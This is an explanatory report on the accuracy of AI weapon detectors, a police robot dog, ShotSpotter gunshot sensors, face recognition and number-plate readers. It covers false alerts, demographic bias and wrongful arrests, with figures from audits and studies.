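Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania tried a third approach, which uses Wi-Fi signals to look for concealed weapons. CurvePoint, a company that grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University, makes the sensors. Small devices near the entrances measure how people and the things they carry change the way radio waves bounce around them. Software looks for patterns it has learned to associate with a weapon and can alert staff by text or email. The system needs no cameras, which is an advantage for privacy.

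Hempfield joined a group of 15 districts expected to try an AI weapon detector, according to Reese (2025) in *Hempfield Area joins Chartiers Valley in piloting AI weapon detector*. By November 2026 the school had switched it off. The detector had trouble telling weapons from binders, metal water bottles and battery packs, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026). The school had hoped for 95 percent accuracy, but superintendent Mark Holtzman said, "It's not near 95%, I could tell you that much."

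CurvePoint's chief executive, Skip Smith, said the school had been a test site, never an operational deployment, and blamed "environmental challenges" for the unreliable results. The arrangement seems to have protected the school fairly well. The district will get its money back, and it had kept its existing OpenGate walk-through detectors. It was already buying more for its five elementary schools with $121,000 from a federal safety grant, according to WPXI's *Hempfield Area School District is adding weapons detection systems* (2026).

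Even 95 percent accuracy might have disappointed the school. Accuracy usually means the share of all judgments that are correct, and nearly all the judgments at a school entrance concern unarmed students. If 2,000 students came in each morning and the system was wrong about 5 percent of them, it would send about 100 false alerts a day, or 18,000 over a 180-day school year. A system that never sent an alert would be almost 100 percent accurate but would find no weapons. It would be better for the next test to set separate goals for how many weapons the system finds and how many students it stops by mistake.

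### When the camera rides on a robot

Police in England have tried putting a weapon detector on a robot dog. Nottinghamshire Police announced a three-month trial in 2025, run by the force's firearms training team. The robot has wheels on its four feet, can climb stairs and costs £24,000 (about $32,200), according to Biometric Update's *UK police force to test robot dog equipped with AI analytics*. American departments have paid far more for Spot. The Nottinghamshire robot also has thermal cameras and can make three-dimensional scans of a room, according to West Bridgford Wire's *‘Robo-Dog’ robotic canine arrives in Nottinghamshire for police testing*.

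Its designer, Nathan Wallace, told the BBC in *Police test robot dog for potential UK rollout* that the robot's AI camera can detect handguns, knives, baseball bats and hammers. The Independent's *Meet revolutionary police robo-dog with weapon-detecting AI camera hitting UK streets* added that the camera works in the dark. These are claims from the launch, and none of the launch reports gave a sensitivity or false-alarm rate.

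The force planned to use the robot in training scenarios that might include armed sieges, hostage negotiations and building searches, according to Hello Rayo's *Officers in Nottinghamshire testing 'revolutionary' robot dog*. The results were to go to the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, and the robot could have entered service in 2026 if the trial succeeded. The trial may well have gone to plan, but the results don't appear to have been published, and other forces can't learn from it unless they are.

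Detection is harder from a moving robot than from a fixed camera. A fixed camera has the same background all day, so its installer can adjust it for a coat rack that keeps causing alarms. A robot's background changes from room to room. Its camera shakes as it walks, which can blur a small object such as a pistol. The camera also points up from near the floor, where tables hide people's hands and ceiling lights can turn a person into a silhouette. Much of the available training material, such as film stills and images from ceiling cameras, shows guns from quite different angles.

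Poor light adds to the problem. *Accurate and Efficient Two-Stage Gun Detection in Video* lists changing light, low video quality and the small size of guns among the main reasons guns are hard to detect, and all three may be factors in a barricaded apartment. A thermal camera can find a person in the dark, but a hammer at room temperature may barely stand out from the wall behind it.

Bats and hammers pose a further problem because public training sets concentrate on guns and knives. *Real-Time Threat Detection from Surveillance Cameras using Machine Learning* had to use new smartphone footage of 15 scenes to cover blunt weapons. The full training set, including guns and knives from a public collection, had 7,959 images. A detector trained on so few scenes may not recognize a hammer in an unfamiliar kitchen. Even if it does, the hammer is probably there for ordinary household use.

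The robot's one big advantage is that it can move closer. Going from 15 meters to five makes a pistol three times as long in the image, and the operator can also try another angle or turn on a light. The robot's low viewpoint may even be better than a ceiling camera's for a gun lying on the floor.

The base rate is also higher at a siege, because police send a robot dog there when they already suspect that someone is armed. Suppose the robot sees 200 people in such incidents and 100 of them have weapons. A mediocre detector that flags 60 percent of armed people and 5 percent of unarmed people would produce 60 true alerts and 5 false ones, so about 92 percent of its alerts would be right. But it would miss 40 armed people, so about 30 percent of the 135 people it did not flag would be armed.

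At a siege, then, the main risk is that officers will take the lack of an alert to mean the building is safe. An alert may help the operator notice something on the video while he is busy steering, but the absence of one shouldn't persuade anyone to walk in. On routine patrol at an apartment complex, where almost nobody is armed, the same detector would raise many false alarms, and its 5 percent error rate would lead police to stop one innocent resident in 20.

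The Nottinghamshire trial could have measured this fairly cheaply. Officers could have played suspects, holding real weapons in some runs and phones, flashlights or nothing in others, with the lights on and off. The share of correct alerts in these runs would be a poor guide to real use, because the organizers choose how many people are armed. Sensitivity and the false-alarm rate would apply better to real use, and could be put into the precision formula with a realistic base rate for a siege or a patrol.

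## Gunshot detection: alert accuracy and effects on crime

Gunshot alerts are harder to verify than gun alerts from school cameras, where staff can usually find the student and see what he was holding. Police who answer a gunshot alert often find an empty street, so nobody can say for certain whether the alert was right. Much of the dispute over ShotSpotter, the leading gunshot detection system, is about how to count these unconfirmed alerts. The system is made by SoundThinking, a California company that was itself called ShotSpotter until 2023.

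Researchers know more about gunshot sensors than about most other detection tools that police use. The first evaluation came out in 1998, and several cities turned on sensors in some districts years before others, which lets researchers compare districts with and without them.

### From a bang to a dispatch

A ShotSpotter network has about 20 microphones per square mile. Sound travels at roughly 343 meters a second, so a bang reaches the nearest microphone first. If it reaches microphone 1 half a second before microphone 2, the source is about 170 meters closer to microphone 1. In symbols,

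d₁ − d₂ = c · (t₁ − t₂),

where *d* is the distance from the source to each microphone, *t* is the arrival time and *c* is the speed of sound. Nobody needs to know when the shot happened, because the subtraction removes it. All the points that fit this equation lie on a curve. A third microphone gives a second curve, and the shot should lie where the two cross. More microphones help, because two curves can cross twice and every measurement has some error. The system also uses the angle at which the sound arrives, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021).

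Buildings make gunshots harder to locate. If a sound reaches one microphone only after bouncing off a wall, and the detour adds a tenth of a second, the calculated difference between the microphones' distances from the shot is off by 34 meters. *The Impact of Gunshot Detection Technology on Gun Violence* (Piza, Mohler and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of field tests that found typical errors of 10 to 25 meters, close enough to identify the right block. Pittsburgh's police also ran a live-fire test of ShotSpotter, but *Precision and accuracy of acoustic gunshot location in an urban environment* (2021), which analyzed the system's accuracy, was written by people who worked for its maker and owned part of the company.

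Software flags sounds that resemble gunfire and sends the recordings to a company review center. An employee there listens to them, looks at the shape of the sound wave and is supposed to decide within a minute whether they were gunfire. Reviewers dismiss most of the sounds. When they judge a sound to be gunfire, police receive a location, the number of shots and a note if there seem to be several shooters or an automatic weapon. In New York in June 2023, alerts went out an average of 43 seconds after the sound. Police took another 50 seconds to dispatch officers, who arrived three minutes later.

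Chicago police gave these alerts the same priority as a gun crime in progress and warned officers that offenders might still be there. Nobody involved has seen what happened unless a street camera covers the location.

### What officers find

Chicago's inspector general examined 50,176 alerts that the city's police responded to between January 2020 and May 2021. Officers found evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 cases, which is 9.1 percent of all alerts, or 10.9 percent of the 41,830 with a recorded outcome. The higher figure is probably fairer because the 8,346 alerts without an outcome may largely be duplicates. The city had tagged 8,379 alerts as duplicates, which is nearly the same number.

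New York's results were similar. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* (2024) checked eight months of alerts and found that police had confirmed between 8 and 20 percent as shootings. The table shows the results for June 2023.

| Police finding | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% |
| Unconfirmed: not enough evidence either way | 771 | 82% |
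| Unfounded, such as firecrackers | 47 | 5% |

SoundThinking and New York's police both reject using confirmed shootings to measure alert accuracy. They argue that missing evidence doesn't prove that nobody fired, since a revolver keeps its empty casings, a shooter can pick casings up, and a bullet may end up in a lawn. New York's police added that detectives may confirm a shooting later, although the department doesn't track how often this happens. SoundThinking also points out, in *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood*, that Chicago's inspector general used incomplete records to study how police used the tool and didn't test the tool itself.

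The company's reply is partly right, because the audit leaves a wide range of possible accuracy. If every unconfirmed alert was a real shot, 95 percent of New York's alerts that month were correct, and if none was, only 13 percent were. But the reply also undermines the company's best evidence, because a city that can't tell whether an alert was wrong can't confirm that it was right. New York also defined a confirmed shooting broadly. A 911 call reporting a shooting could be enough, so most of the 771 unconfirmed alerts presumably lacked even that.

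Emergency calls allow a rough estimate of how many alerts were real gunshots. In Hampton, Virginia, which used another vendor's sensors, about 18 percent of all alerts had a matching 911 call, compared with about 39 percent of those where police found physical evidence of a shot, according to a study by Litch and Orrison that Piza and colleagues review. If every real shot had a 39 percent chance of drawing a call and false alerts drew none, then 18 ÷ 39, or about 46 percent, of the alerts were real. The same calculation for nearby Newport News gives 56 percent. The true share could be lower, because people also call about fireworks, or higher, because shots that leave evidence may be easier to hear. Still, "about half" is more plausible than either extreme, at least for those older systems.

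A controlled live test would be better. Police could fire guns into bullet traps and set off fireworks on the same streets, without telling the reviewers when, and count how often the reviewers identified each sound correctly.

### A score that false alarms can raise

New York's contract requires ShotSpotter to detect 90 percent of outdoor gunfire in the covered areas and locate it within 25 meters. It excludes silenced guns and small-caliber rounds. The score is

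alerts sent ÷ (alerts sent + shootings missed or wrongly dismissed).

The company's score divides all its alerts, including false ones, by those alerts plus the confirmed shootings it missed or dismissed. It therefore doesn't measure sensitivity, the share of actual shootings detected. In February 2022, the company sent 105 alerts in Manhattan and missed or dismissed 30 confirmed shootings, for a score of 78 percent. Sending 165 more alerts about fireworks would have raised the score to 90 percent without detecting any more shootings.

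The auditors' figures suggest that ShotSpotter's score would be much lower if only confirmed shootings counted as detections. In 2022, police in Manhattan received 1,518 alerts and told the company about 213 shootings it had missed or dismissed, which gives 88 percent under the contract's formula. If 20 percent of the alerts were confirmed shootings, the highest rate the auditors found in any month, the system caught about 304 confirmed shootings and missed 213, a sensitivity of about 59 percent. Manhattan had the worst results of any borough, partly because tall buildings and street noise interfere with the sensors, and by early 2023 all five boroughs were above 90 percent on the contract's measure. Type Investigations (2024), working with South Side Weekly, reported that ShotSpotter had also routinely failed to detect shootings inside its coverage area in Chicago.

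The New York City Comptroller later refused to register the city's ShotSpotter contract renewal, objecting that the renewal broke purchasing rules and that the contract gave the company a strong incentive to send too many alerts (*Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*).

### Response times near the sensors and elsewhere

Police reach gunfire sooner with an alert. In June 2023, New York's officers took an average of 3 minutes 50 seconds to arrive after an alert and 5 minutes 28 seconds after a 911 call about shots fired outdoors. The difference of 1 minute 38 seconds is well short of the five minutes that public figures had suggested. The police say the true gain is larger because people hesitate before calling. That is reasonable, although the 43 seconds the company needs to send an alert offsets some of the extra gain.

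An alert also gives a more exact location. Piza and colleagues used vehicle-tracking data from Kansas City, Missouri, and Chicago to see where patrol cars stopped and how long they took after coming within 500 meters of the scene.

| Incident | Kansas City, after an alert | Kansas City, after a call | Chicago, after an alert | Chicago, after a call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shots fired | 267 seconds | 391 seconds | 139 seconds | 149 seconds |
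| Non-fatal shooting | 428 seconds | 383 seconds | 85 seconds | 95 seconds |
| Fatal shooting | 140 seconds | 418 seconds | 63 seconds | 60 seconds |

Driving 500 meters normally takes about a minute, so the longer times probably include time officers spent looking for the right spot. For reports of shots fired, officers in Kansas City stopped about 36 meters from the reported place after an alert and 55 meters after a call. In Chicago, the advantage of alerts over calls was only five meters and ten seconds.

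Reaching a victim sooner could save a life even if police never find the shooter. Of New York's 122 confirmed shootings in June 2023, 33 had no 911 call, so a victim might have gone unnoticed without an alert. The University of Chicago Crime Lab's *Researchers* (2024) argues that ShotSpotter gets first aid to victims faster, points to new data on how many of them die, and links to its code so others can check the analysis. The lab had helped Chicago's police set up the district centers that handled the alerts, so it wasn't a complete outsider. In a study of 627 shootings in Camden, New Jersey, police drove the victim to the hospital in 36 percent of cases that began with an alert, against 4 percent of those that began with a call, but victims in the alert cases weren't significantly less likely to die.

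Officers who are checking an alert can't answer another call. This burden looks modest in New York, where officers spent about 427 hours in June 2023 on alerts they couldn't confirm, or just over one twelve-hour shift a day across the city. If two officers went each time, the total would be about two and a half shifts a day. Chicago had around 97 alerts a day, three times as many as New York.

Topper measured how gunshot sensors affected other police work by comparing Chicago's police districts, which got the sensors at different times between 2016 and 2022. After the sensors arrived, police took about a minute longer to send officers to other urgent 911 calls, and those officers reached the scene nearly two minutes later than before. The delays were worst when few officers were on duty and alerts were frequent, as one would expect if the alerts caused them. Officers also became about 9 percent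 less likely to make an arrest on those calls, with a notable drop for domestic violence.

Chicago's sensors stopped sending alerts to police in September 2024, which should have reversed their effect on response times. The UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* reported that urgent response times improved by 4.2 minutes after the shutdown in police beats that had used the sensors, about twice the gain elsewhere. But the project compared six mostly spring and summer months before the shutdown with six mostly fall and winter months after it. City Journal's *A Weak Justification for Dropping ShotSpotter* criticized the project for using different time periods for crime and for response times, and said the city doesn't record response times reliably.

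SoundThinking made a more detailed objection in *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures*. Using the project's own data, it showed that the beats with sensors were up to 1.8 minutes slower than the others in the spring and early summer of 2024, about level when the sensors were switched off, and more than two minutes faster only from December. It concluded that the seasons explain the change. That may be so, but one year of data can't show that the same gap opens every winter. Testing that requires data from earlier winters, when the sensors were still on. Until somebody makes that comparison, Topper's study is the better evidence that alerts slow down responses to other calls, since it doesn't depend on a single switch-off date.

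### Casings, guns and solved cases

Sensors seem to help police collect evidence. In Kansas City, officers collected 30 percent more ballistic evidence, such as shell casings, in the sensor area than in a matched area without sensors. They also recovered about 11 percent more guns, although that result fell just short of statistical significance. *Staggered deployment of gunshot detection technology in Chicago, IL* (Connealy, Piza and colleagues, 2024) found a similar 11 percent increase in gun recoveries, or about 172 more guns across the covered districts. Each gun recovered may prevent a crime. But police may have found some of these guns without the sensors, since more patrols in an area also lead to more searches.

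The gain looks smaller for individual shootings. In Chicago, police were 45 percent more likely to recover a gun after a fatal shooting if it happened within the sensor area, but no more likely after a non-fatal one. In Kansas City, police were no more likely to recover a gun after either kind of shooting.

Police did not solve more shootings either. Piza and colleagues compared shootings inside each city's sensor area with similar shootings outside it and found no significant difference in case clearance (the share of cases police close, usually with an arrest) for fatal or non-fatal shootings in either city. In Wilmington, Delaware, which linked its sensors to street cameras, police solved a smaller share of shootings afterwards. A casing can link two shootings to the same gun, but detectives often still need a witness to identify the shooter.

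### Do shootings fall?

Connealy and colleagues used monthly police data from 2008 to 2019 to test whether sensors reduce gun violence in Chicago. The city installed sensors in 11 phases, first in about three square miles in 2012 and then across much of the South and West Sides in 2017 and 2018. The researchers compared each newly covered district with a weighted combination of districts that didn't yet have sensors. They chose the weights so that the combination matched the covered district's earlier trends in shootings and resembled it in poverty, other crime, cameras and arrests. If sensors prevent shootings, the covered districts should have had fewer of them than their comparisons.

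Fatal shootings, non-fatal shootings, other gun crimes and 911 calls about gunfire did not change significantly. This is stronger evidence than a before-and-after count, but the method is limited because, by the end, the sensor area had about 80 percent of the city's fatal shootings, which left few equally violent districts for comparison.

Mostly the same team got a different result when they compared Chicago street by street. Their report to the Justice Department's research institute estimated about 16 more fatal shootings, 78 more non-fatal ones and 115 more gun assaults and robberies in the sensor areas. The microphones are unlikely to have caused this increase. Violence was probably already rising faster on the covered streets than on the streets chosen to match them. The result depends heavily on the comparison used, though neither analysis found a reduction.

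In Kansas City, where the sensor area stayed the same from 2012, residents made 22 percent fewer calls about gunfire than in the matched area, while shootings, gun assaults and armed robberies didn't change. There may have been fewer shots that hit nobody, or residents may have stopped calling because they expected the sensors to alert police. Police therefore shouldn't count fewer calls as a fall in gunfire.

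Doucette and others compared 68 large metropolitan counties from 1999 to 2016. Gun homicides, murder arrests and weapons arrests did not change significantly in counties that adopted ShotSpotter. This is weak evidence against a local effect, because sensors rarely cover a whole county. If the covered streets had a fifth of a county's gun homicides and sensors prevented a tenth of those, the county's total would fall by only 2 percent, too little to notice.

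Mares estimated that Cincinnati's sensors reduced gun assaults by 46 percent, and a recent study of Winston-Salem, North Carolina, found 24 percent fewer violent gun crimes. Bias toward the technology is an unlikely explanation for the Cincinnati result, since Mares had earlier found no significant fall in violent crime in St. Louis. But police may have made other changes in the same neighborhoods at the same time, and if the sensors alone produced an effect that large, it should have appeared in Chicago or Kansas City too. Sensors may help where police have enough officers to answer every alert quickly and follow up on shell casings, but so far that is a guess.

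### Cities renew, cancel and reconsider

Chicago signed a three-year contract for $33 million in 2018, or about $11 million a year. At the pace the inspector general measured, the city paid roughly $3,400 for each alert that led to evidence of a gun crime. Brandon Johnson promised during his mayoral campaign to end the contract, and did so in 2024. On November 18, 2026, the city council gave the city's chief procurement officer 30 days to award a replacement contract or explain the delay (Lum, 2026, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*).

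Other cities have kept the system. Detroit's council narrowly renewed its contract in June (Kinchen, 2026, *Detroit City Council extends contract with controversial ShotSpotter program*). Phoenix renewed a $6 million contract despite limited data showing that the technology works, according to Buchanan (2026, *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech*).

A council could reasonably pay for gunshot detection to get help to victims faster and recover more casings, even if shootings don't fall. But it should write those goals into the contract and measure them, along with the delay to other emergency calls. New York's police told the comptroller that they couldn't evaluate the system before the renewal date, although almost six months remained.

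### Stops on streets with many alerts

False alarms mostly affect the people who live near the sensors. In Chicago's first sensor area, 90 percent of residents were non-white, compared with 51 percent in the whole city. The gap was smaller for the full network, at 68 percent compared with 50 percent. In both Chicago and New York, sensor placement broadly followed shootings, so it isn't evidence that the police chose these neighborhoods because of race. But the placement still leads officers looking for a gunman to stop Black and Latino residents more often than they otherwise would, including after alerts set off by fireworks.

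Chicago police documented stops after 1,056 of the 50,176 alerts, or 2.1 percent, and stopped 1,740 people. During these stops, officers patted someone down after 825 of the 1,056 alerts and recovered a gun after 152, or about one in seven. The inspector general warned that officers may have failed to link some stops to the alerts that prompted them.

Past alerts also affected stops that weren't responses to a specific alert. The inspector general's staff read 72 stop reports that mentioned ShotSpotter but didn't match an alert. In ten of them, officers had cited the number of past alerts in the area to help justify the stop or what they did during it. One of the ten stops led to the arrest of a man who had thrown a loaded gun onto a roof. In another, a man crossing the street swore at officers, who noticed something heavy in his hoodie pocket. They patted him down partly "due to many Shot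 Spotter alerts and gang activity" nearby, and found no weapon.

Under US law, being in a high-crime area isn't enough to justify a stop, but officers may weigh it with other facts. If many alerts are false, they can make a street look more dangerous in police records than it is, and police may then stop more people there. Checking for confirmed shootings before citing a street's record would largely avoid this.

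The greater danger is that officers arrive expecting a gunman. At about 11:30 p.m. on January 25, 2024, three Chicago officers responded to a ShotSpotter alert in the 8500 block of South Winchester Avenue, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Chicago police officer fired gun toward boy after hearing fireworks, COPA says* (2024). They saw a boy standing near a house. As one officer got out of the car, there was a loud bang, and the officer fired toward the boy. The Civilian Office of Police Accountability (COPA), which investigates the city's police shootings, later determined that the bang was fireworks. The bullets missed the boy, nobody had shot at the officers, and police recovered no weapon.

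The fireworks that startled the officer went off after the alert, so they aren't evidence that the alert was false. A 911 call about gunfire could also have brought the officers there in the same state of mind, so this one case can't show that sensors make such shootings more likely. To find out, COPA or the police would have to compare how often officers draw or fire their guns after alerts with how often they do so after 911 calls about gunfire.

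## Face recognition and number-plate alerts

A face or number-plate alert points officers to a particular person or car, while a gunshot alert sends them to a street. If a face or number-plate alert is wrong, the person officers stop usually does not know why.

### One face, a database or a crowd

Face recognition software converts a photo of a face into numbers and compares them with the numbers from other photos. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and the software reports a match if the score reaches a threshold. NIST, the US standards institute, tests many of these programs and cautions in *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) that a score isn't the probability that two photos show the same person.

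The simplest face recognition task is to compare one face with one record, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it. Because the system makes only one comparison, there is only one chance of a false match.

Detectives more often need to search a database with a photo of an unknown suspect. British police run around 25,000 such searches a month against about 19 million photos of people taken into custody, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the software. The software returns the most similar photos. If the culprit isn't in the database, a search with no minimum similarity score still returns photos of the innocent people who resemble him most, and a larger database is likely to contain a closer lookalike.

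Live face recognition compares everyone who walks past a camera with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales used it, according to the UK Parliament's research office, POST (2026).

False alerts increase with both the size of the watchlist and the number of people scanned. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people with probability *f*. With *N* photos on the watchlist, the chance that an innocent passer-by sets off an alert is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, or about *N* × *f* while the result is small. If *M* innocent people pass, police can expect roughly *M* × *N* × *f* false alerts, so doubling either the watchlist or the crowd roughly doubles them.

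The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) gives a value for *f*. The laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, used video from five police deployments in London and Cardiff, where 401 volunteers had each walked past the cameras about ten times. It compared the video with 180,000 custody photos of other people, so any match was false. At a threshold that some police have used, nearly 4,000 walks produced seven false alerts, or about one per 100 million comparisons. The table applies that rate to different lists and crowds.

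| People scanned | False alerts with 1,800 photos | With 18,000 photos | With 180,000 photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 | 18 | 175 |
| 1 million | 18 | 175 | 1,750 |
| 3 million | 53 | 530 | 5,300 |

The seven false alerts came from only three people, so the true rate could easily be half or twice the estimated rate.

The software found 89 percent of the volunteers when their photos were on the list. The figure ranged from 84 percent on one day in Oxford Street to 93 percent at Piccadilly Circus. At the strictest threshold reported, the software gave no false alerts but found only 83 percent of the volunteers. Police had asked the volunteers not to look down at their phones, so the software would probably miss more people on an ordinary day.

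### Differences by sex, age and skin color

The largest gaps in the British tests come from the software police use for national photo searches. For the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), staff searched 180,000 custody photos for the same volunteers, who weren't in them. The database had roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women, so its makeup can't explain the differences below.

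| Group | Searches that returned a false match |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |
| Aged 21–29 | 5.2% |
| Aged 42–76 | 0.1% |

Women overall had a rate of 3.8 percent, against 1.5 percent for men. The figure for white people probably rests on a single false match, so the exact ratio between the rates for white and Black people is unreliable. But a gap this wide is very unlikely to be due to chance.

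Those figures are for one threshold. At a stricter one, the software made no false matches for any group, but it found only 92 percent of the people who were in the database. It found 98 percent of Asian volunteers, 91 percent of white volunteers and 87 percent of Black volunteers.

A false match in a photo search harms someone whose custody photo is in the database by making them a possible suspect. Police still had an interest in the looser setting because it gives them more leads. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reported that forces had persuaded officials to reverse a measure that reduced the bias, after complaining that it produced fewer potential suspects. A minister told Parliament that in March 2024 the Home Office had received draft findings of possible bias (Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026)). The UK's data protection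 regulator, the ICO, learned of it only in late 2025, which it called "disappointing" in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

The problem appears smaller in Corsight's live software. At the threshold that produced the seven false alerts, differences between groups weren't statistically significant, although seven is too few to conclude much from. When the testers loosened the threshold by five points, Black women had a false-alert rate about five times the average. With 18,000 photos on the watchlist, that would be roughly one false alert for every 375 Black women who walked past, well above the ceiling of one in 1,000 that British police guidance suggests.

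NIST uses far more photos, taken from visa-style applications and border crossings. In its example of such gaps, East Asian women were about 200 times as likely as East European women to get a false match, and West African women about 19 times as likely. These ratios partly reflect the makeup of the database, which held 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 East European women and 10,675 West African women. If false matches mostly pair women from the same region, adjusting for those numbers gives both East Asian and West African women a false match rate per comparison about 50 to 60 times that of East European women.

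Better software can shrink these gaps. The program chosen for Britain's new national service, made by Idemia, found every listed person with no false matches in any group across a range of thresholds, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. The Home Office planned to start operational tests of a replacement in early 2026. The software has improved a lot over the past decade. In a talk, NIST's Patrick Grother showed two photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two programs from 2014 failed to match them, while programs from 2024 and 2025 matched them at a threshold that wrongly pairs fewer than one in two million strangers. But crime-scene photos are often much worse than test photos, so error rates are probably higher in investigations than in the laboratory.

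### London's live cameras

The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, usually mounts its face recognition cameras on a van near a busy street. In the period covered by its latest annual report, September 2024 to September 2025, the cameras scanned more than three million faces and produced ten false alerts, and the deployments led to 962 arrests, according to the force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). More than a quarter of the arrests involved violence against women and girls.

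Nobody was arrested because of a false alert. Officers let four of the ten wrongly flagged people walk on and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. The campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out that most people the system flagged weren't wanted for arrest, which suggests there were at least 1,900 alerts. Many of the people not wanted for arrest would be people police were checking on, such as sex offenders under court orders. On these figures, more than 99 percent of alerts identified the right person.

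Face recognition in London has performed far better than the gun detectors, scanners and gunshot sensors, partly because its false-alert rate is low, at about one in 300,000. That rate is lower than the Corsight test would suggest, but London uses different software, and a stricter threshold would also reduce false alerts. The figures don't show how many wanted people walked past without an alert, because nobody knows who they were.

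Other British trials had equally few false alerts but very different numbers of arrests.

| Trial | Faces scanned | False alerts | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, year to September 2025 | over 3 million | 10 | 962 |
| Fixed cameras in Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | over 470,000 | 1 | 173 |
| London rail police | over 500,000 | 1 | none directly |

The Croydon arrests come from SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026), and the false alert comes from Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. The rail trial cost £320,000, according to Liang's (2026) *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. Croydon has a lot of crime, and more than 60 percent of the people arrested there had committed their offenses locally, so a camera there was more likely to scan someone on the list. Even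 accurate software finds few suspects at a station if few of them use it. In Sussex, police scanned 180,000 faces and got 61 alerts, all correct, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*.

The Metropolitan Police also reported that crime in the Croydon area fell by 10.5 percent compared with the same months a year earlier (Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* (2026)). Arresting 173 wanted people may well have prevented some crimes, but the reported fall, like the Huntington Park figures, is a before-and-after comparison from a single place.

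Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged in the annual report were Black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* (2025). The force said the sample was very small and the imbalance wasn't statistically significant. Whether it was significant depends on the proportion of Black people among those who passed the cameras. If it was a quarter, the chance of eight or more Black people among ten false alerts would be about one in 2,400, assuming errors were equally likely for everyone. The chance would exceed 5 percent only if at least about half the passers-by were Black. The cause might be the software, or it might be a watchlist with many Black people on it, since a false match usually pairs people who look alike, but the effect on an innocent person who is stopped is the same.

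Professor Pete Fussey similarly argued in Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts* that seven false matches in the force's earlier laboratory test were a weak basis for telling the public that the system isn't biased.

### Wrongful arrests and what officers didn't check

Shaun Thompson walked past a live camera near London Bridge in February 2024, and the system wrongly matched him to a wanted man. Officers asked for his fingerprints and let him go after he showed them a copy of his passport. His documents should have settled the matter quickly, but the officers seem to have trusted the alert more than him. He told the BBC the stop was "intimidating" and "aggressive". He and Big Brother Watch challenged the policy in court and lost, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*.

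Photo searches have led to worse mistakes, because detectives can act on them days later without having seen the suspect. In January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer, at home in Southampton over a burglary in Milton Keynes, about 100 miles away. The Guardian reported that they held him for almost ten hours. The national database had his photo from an earlier arrest that had come to nothing. Thames Valley Police said officers had compared the images themselves, but Choudhury thought the burglar looked about ten years younger. Police handcuffed him without checking where he had been on the day of the burglary. A minister told Parliament in March that Britain's police inspectorate was examining whether photo searches have led to wrongful arrests (Parallel Parliament).

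In New York, police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 after a woman reported a man who had exposed himself to her. Face recognition had identified Williams as a possible suspect, and the woman picked him out of a photo lineup. He was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described, and the detectives could have compared his height with her description before they arrested him. His phone's location records also placed him miles away. Prosecutors dropped the case that summer.

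Angela Lipps, from Tennessee, spent more than five months in jail in 2025. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, had used face recognition on images of a bank fraud suspect, and a detective judged that Lipps looked like her. Lipps's bank records showed she had been in Tennessee at the time, more than 1,000 miles from the crimes. Police didn't interview her until December, and prosecutors dropped the charges on Christmas Eve.

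The lineup in the Williams case shows why a witness is a weak check on a face match. The software searches a huge number of people for the one who looks most like the culprit, so if it picks an innocent man, he is likely to be a close lookalike, and an honest witness may choose him too. Detroit police wrongly arrested a different man, Robert Williams, in 2020 after a similar search and lineup. Under a 2024 settlement, they may no longer arrest anyone based only on a face match and a lineup that follows directly from it. They also need evidence from a separate source, such as phone records or fingerprints.

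These are individual cases, and no country appears to publish wrongful arrests as a share of photo searches. Britain alone runs about 300,000 searches a year, and many of them presumably help to catch the right person. The software can also help in cases with no suspect. India's government told a court in 2018 that Delhi's police had, within four days, matched 2,930 missing children with photos of children in care homes, though a match doesn't mean that the child returned home.

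### Number plates

A plate reader photographs each passing car, converts the plate into text and checks it against a list of stolen or wanted vehicles. Plates are much easier to match than faces because each one is supposed to be unique. A misread character causes a false alert only if the wrong text is on the list. For example, a camera that reads 50,000 plates a day and gets 1 percent wrong would produce 500 wrong readings. If one in 1,000 of those matched a listed plate, police would get a false alert every other day. As with faces, a longer list or a busier road leads to more false alerts.

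San Francisco police stopped Denise Green at gunpoint in 2009 after a number-plate reader misread a 3 as a 7. They were looking for a gray GMC truck, and she was driving a burgundy Lexus. Officers made her kneel in handcuffs before anyone compared her plate with the listed one. A federal appeals court let her sue, and the city later settled. In 2023, police in Española, New Mexico, held a 21-year-old woman and her 12-year-old sister at gunpoint after a plate reader misread a 2 as a 7.

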